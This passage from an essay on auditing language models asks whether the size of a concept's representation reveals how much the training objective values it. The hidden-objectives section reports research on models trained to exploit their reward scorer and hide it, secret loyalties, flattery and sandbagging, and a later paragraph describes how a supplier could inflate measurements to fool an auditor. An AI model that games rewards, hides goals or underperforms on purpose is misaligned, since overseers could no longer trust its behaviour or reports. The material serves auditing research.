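which the auditor can calculate from two runs of the model without knowing the right answers. For example, if the deletion lowers the probability of "penicillin" from 0.8 to 0.5 and one other word takes up the rest, the expected loss rises by 0.19.

Suppose that deleting allergies raises the loss by an average of 0.002 per word and deleting the billing codes raises it by 0.010. The codes then have five times the effect on the average loss, even though the yes/no counts were equal. But if only 5% of notes mention an allergy and the whole increase occurs in those notes, the loss there rises by 0.04 per word, four times the figure for billing codes. The model relies heavily on allergies in those notes, but their average effect is small because few notes mention them.

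This calculation leaves out the weights in the loss. If the developers had tripled the loss on every word about allergies, the concept's value would have tripled, but a model that already predicted those words as well as possible would give the same probabilities. Outputs can reveal a weight if it depends on which answer is correct. Suppose that errors on patients who have an allergy count $w$ times as much as errors on those who don't. If $p$ is the true chance of an allergy, the best prediction $q$ satisfies

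$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With a true chance of 5% and a weight of 3, the model would predict 13.6%. An auditor could calculate the weight from that figure without looking at any activations. However, the same excess would appear if allergies had been more common in the training data than in the hospital's notes, so this test can't distinguish the effect of a weight from that of frequency either.

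But deletion can understate the value of a concept such as allergies if the notes also list the drugs a patient must avoid. The ranking can also depend on the tool used to identify concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find directions, then ranked them by the effect of deleting each one. In every model where a single direction carried at least 93% of the variance, the 50 top-ranked directions recurred less often than average when researchers refitted the autoencoder from a different random start.

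Gradients are cheaper than deletions, because one backward pass through the network shows how the loss would respond to a small push in any direction at every layer. But a small push can be a poor guide to complete removal. Take two balanced yes/no concepts, each with its own output. The network stores the first as +5 or −5 and the second as +1 or −1, and the standard logistic function turns each number into a probability:

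| Stored value | Loss | Loss after deletion | Rise | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 0.007 | 0.693 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| ±1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.38 | 0.269 |

The first concept is nearly twice as valuable, but its gradient is 40 times smaller. This is because the network already represents it so strongly that a small change makes little difference. A gradient mostly indicates where training could still improve the network.

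The auditor can also test behaviour directly, by adding an allergy to a note and checking whether the summary mentions it. If 30 of 100 summaries omit the allergy, the hospital has a problem whatever the activations look like. The test wouldn't identify the cause, but it measures the outcome the hospital cares about and requires no theory of how networks allot dimensions.

### A calibration study

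Auditors would have better grounds for trusting a concept's size as a measure of its value if researchers had tested how size responds to value under known conditions. Researchers could train copies of one network on data with two concepts, each with its own output. The copies would share their data, order of examples and starting parameters, but the loss on the first concept would be multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4. Repeating this from ten different starting points would produce 50 networks. The researchers would measure the first concept's size in each network, fit a curve from size to loss multiplier on half of the networks, and use it to predict the multipliers in the other half.

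They would then need to vary the concept's frequency, difficulty and number of labels, and see whether the old curve still worked. Some measures would fail even the first stage. The guarding rank of a yes/no label against linear probes would be 1 in every network that kept the concept, and capacity would stop increasing once the concept had a full dimension.

Nobody appears to have published a study that recovers loss weights from the sizes of concepts. *Multi-Task Convolutional Neural Network for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2017) comes closest to the first stage, with an experiment that varied the loss weight. The network recognized 200 people and, as side tasks, classified the pose, lighting and expression in each photograph. All four tasks used the same 320 features. To find which features mattered to a task, the researchers added up the absolute values of the weights connecting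 each feature to that task's outputs. They trained networks with a total loss weight of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on the side tasks, and found that more features mattered to those tasks when the loss weight was larger.

This directly supports the third premise, that training gives more dimensions to more valuable concepts, but it covers only three settings, and the researchers didn't try to infer the weights. The totals also grew in proportion to the number of classes in each task, so comparing tasks would have been misleading. Because the measure counts individual features, rotating the 320 features could change the result without changing any prediction.

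In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) varied how useful a concept was for predicting the right answer. They added the circular edge of a microscope lens to some photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and trained ten classifiers with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, then measured all ten on the same test images. Their method divides a layer's variance among a list of labelled concepts, and when two concepts are correlated, it assigns their shared variance to the stronger one. At the output, the lens's share of the variance explained by the listed concepts rose from about zero to 43%. The accuracy that depended on the lens also rose, from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of melanoma images had it to 7.0 points at 90%.

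A concept's share of variance can therefore follow its usefulness when everything else stays the same. However, the experiment changed the data rather than the loss weights, and it measured share of variance rather than number of dimensions. The experiment also shows why the choice of layer matters. Even in the classifier trained on images without a lens, the early layers encoded the lens because the test images contained it, and only the later layers filtered it out.

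Rane and colleagues also trained 90 small networks on artificial images for which they could calculate each concept's true share of the variance. In the second-to-last layer, their method assigned 22% of the variance to the wrong concepts, compared with 39% for the best alternative. This experiment tests how accurately the method estimates a concept's variance, but not whether that variance shows how much the training objective values the concept.

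A calibration might also fail to transfer to a network with a different training history. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' activations, using tools that included an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating their outputs. The ranking of the training methods by how easily the quirk could be identified also changed from one quirk to another. These scores don't measure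 how many dimensions a quirk occupies, but they show that a quirk can be much easier to detect in one model's activations than in another's, even when both models show it equally often.

### One model before and after a change of objective

Many of the rival explanations for a concept's size are properties of the concept or the network that stay the same when developers change the objective. For example, allergies have the same labels and the same place in medical language before and after the change. If these properties add a fixed amount to the measured size, subtracting the size before the change from the size after it removes their effect. Comparing allergies with billing codes doesn't remove it, because the two concepts differ in structure as well as value.

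The subtraction is imperfect because a new objective usually comes with new data, and further training can change a layer's coordinates or an estimator's bias. The auditor therefore needs a control, a second copy of the network that trains for as long on the old objective. If allergies go from 1% to 3% of the variance under the new objective and from 1% to 2% in the control, only one percentage point is due to the change of objective. The earlier experiment on BERT had no such control, so the wider spread of gender information after training on profession is hard to interpret.

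Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared language models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They defined a truthfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and a refusal direction as a similar difference between harmful and harmless requests. Post-training hardly changed the truthfulness direction but did change the refusal direction. The post-trained model's refusal direction also worked in the original model, while the original model's had little effect in the post-trained one. The places where Llama-3.1-8B stored facts stayed almost the same, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

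The change in the refusal direction fits what post-training rewards. But developers also use post-training to make models more truthful, and an auditor who looked only for changed directions would have missed that aim. The comparison can't show a change in dimension, because the method represents each concept with exactly one direction.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can have a large effect through very few directions. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted the original weights from the weights after training. For each weight matrix, they kept only the strongest component of the difference,

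$$\Delta W \approx \sigma\, u v^\top,$$

rescaled it to match the full change, and added it to the original model. This recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The component changes a matrix's output for an input $h$ by $\sigma u (v^\top h)$, so the output always moves along the same direction $u$, by an amount that depends on the input.

Models that learned the same kind of reasoning from worked examples or from another model's answers needed more components, and their weights changed 10 to 100 times as much. The size of the weight change therefore depends on the training method as well as on what developers reward. These results concern weights, and a small weight change can rearrange activations that already span many directions. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many dimensions a concept gains when reinforcement learning rewards it more.

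### Exercises in finding hidden objectives

Researchers have tested other auditing methods in exercises where one group trains a model with a secret objective and others try to find it. In the best-known exercise, run in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Among other tools, teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the topics of the directions that became active.

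Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up in which an AI agent replaced the human teams. The agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second process ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The most important tools inspected the model's activations and searched its training data by meaning. The auditor of the hospital's model can't use the search tool, because they have no access to the training data.

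AuditBench extended the test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to a country. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Tool given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
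| A second model that writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations in the direction of honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only text, though tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. Sparse autoencoders, for example, raised the agent's success rate from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16 on one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation. But on the models that were hardest to audit, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with conversation alone.

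Activation tools looked better in other exercises. The activation oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) beat every other interpretability method at extracting secrets from specially trained models, and matched or beat the best text-based method on two of three tasks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Several activation tools showed promise, but only after the game had ended and the researchers knew which models were underperforming on purpose.

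The tools listed for these exercises don't include a concept's dimension or any other measure of its size. One likely reason is that measuring size requires a labelled concept, and the auditors didn't know which concept to look for. Unlike a count of dimensions, a sparse autoencoder can suggest a topic that nobody had thought of.

The results may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes it's unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation between how realistic an implanted behaviour is and how easy it is to audit. Even so, these exercises measured a success rate for each tool, which hasn't been done for dimension.

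### Dimension as a first screen

The best argument for measuring size is that it takes little compute and can narrow a long list of concepts. Suppose the hospital's auditor has 100 concepts to check in a model with 30 layers. One run over the labelled notes provides the activations needed to measure every concept in every layer, while deleting each concept from each layer separately would take 3,000 runs. The auditor could use size to choose ten concepts and run the deletion tests only on those.

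Rane and colleagues provide some evidence that such a screen can work. The error of their variance measure stopped improving at about 250 labelled examples, a realistic number for a medical audit. They also applied their method to a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. After age itself, the method ranked the date of the scan, reaction time and alcohol use highest. A sensitive statistical test confirmed that the model's estimates depended on these three and on none of the five other concepts they checked, including employment status, which a linear probe had ranked first. The method assigned each of the three confirmed concepts less than 1% of the variance, so even a small share could be meaningful.

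They recommend confirming whatever the method picks out with targeted tests, as they did for another model, which predicts binge drinking from brain scans. There, the method pointed to the person's sex. When they retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This evidence supports using variance share, corrected for correlated concepts, rather than counting dimensions, which takes about as much compute and is more sensitive to the number of labels. An auditor who has the loss can also compute gradients for every concept at once with a backward pass, which takes only about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

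A screen also does harm when it misses a neglected concept. Suppose the objective neglects five of the 100 concepts, and four of those five are among the 40 smallest. Testing those 40 would find four neglected concepts, while testing a random 40 would find two on average. The screen would be useful, but the fifth concept might have 50 labels, look large and never get a second test. A screen can also raise false alarms, as a screen by variance would have done for the hard feature in the parity experiment. Nobody knows how often a screen by dimension would make either mistake, because no one has done the calibration study.

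A supplier who knew the auditor would count dimensions for drug allergies could also inflate the count by adding hidden units with outgoing weights of zero. The auditor could detect this by deleting the concept, because the summaries would barely change.

Size is more useful for monitoring successive versions of one model. The auditor can use the same notes, labels and layer each time, and a sudden drop in size is a reason to run the other tests. For example, an update might merge the activations for several rare allergies, as happens to rare classes in an unbalanced classifier. The size would then fall, and the auditor would know which allergies to check in the summaries.
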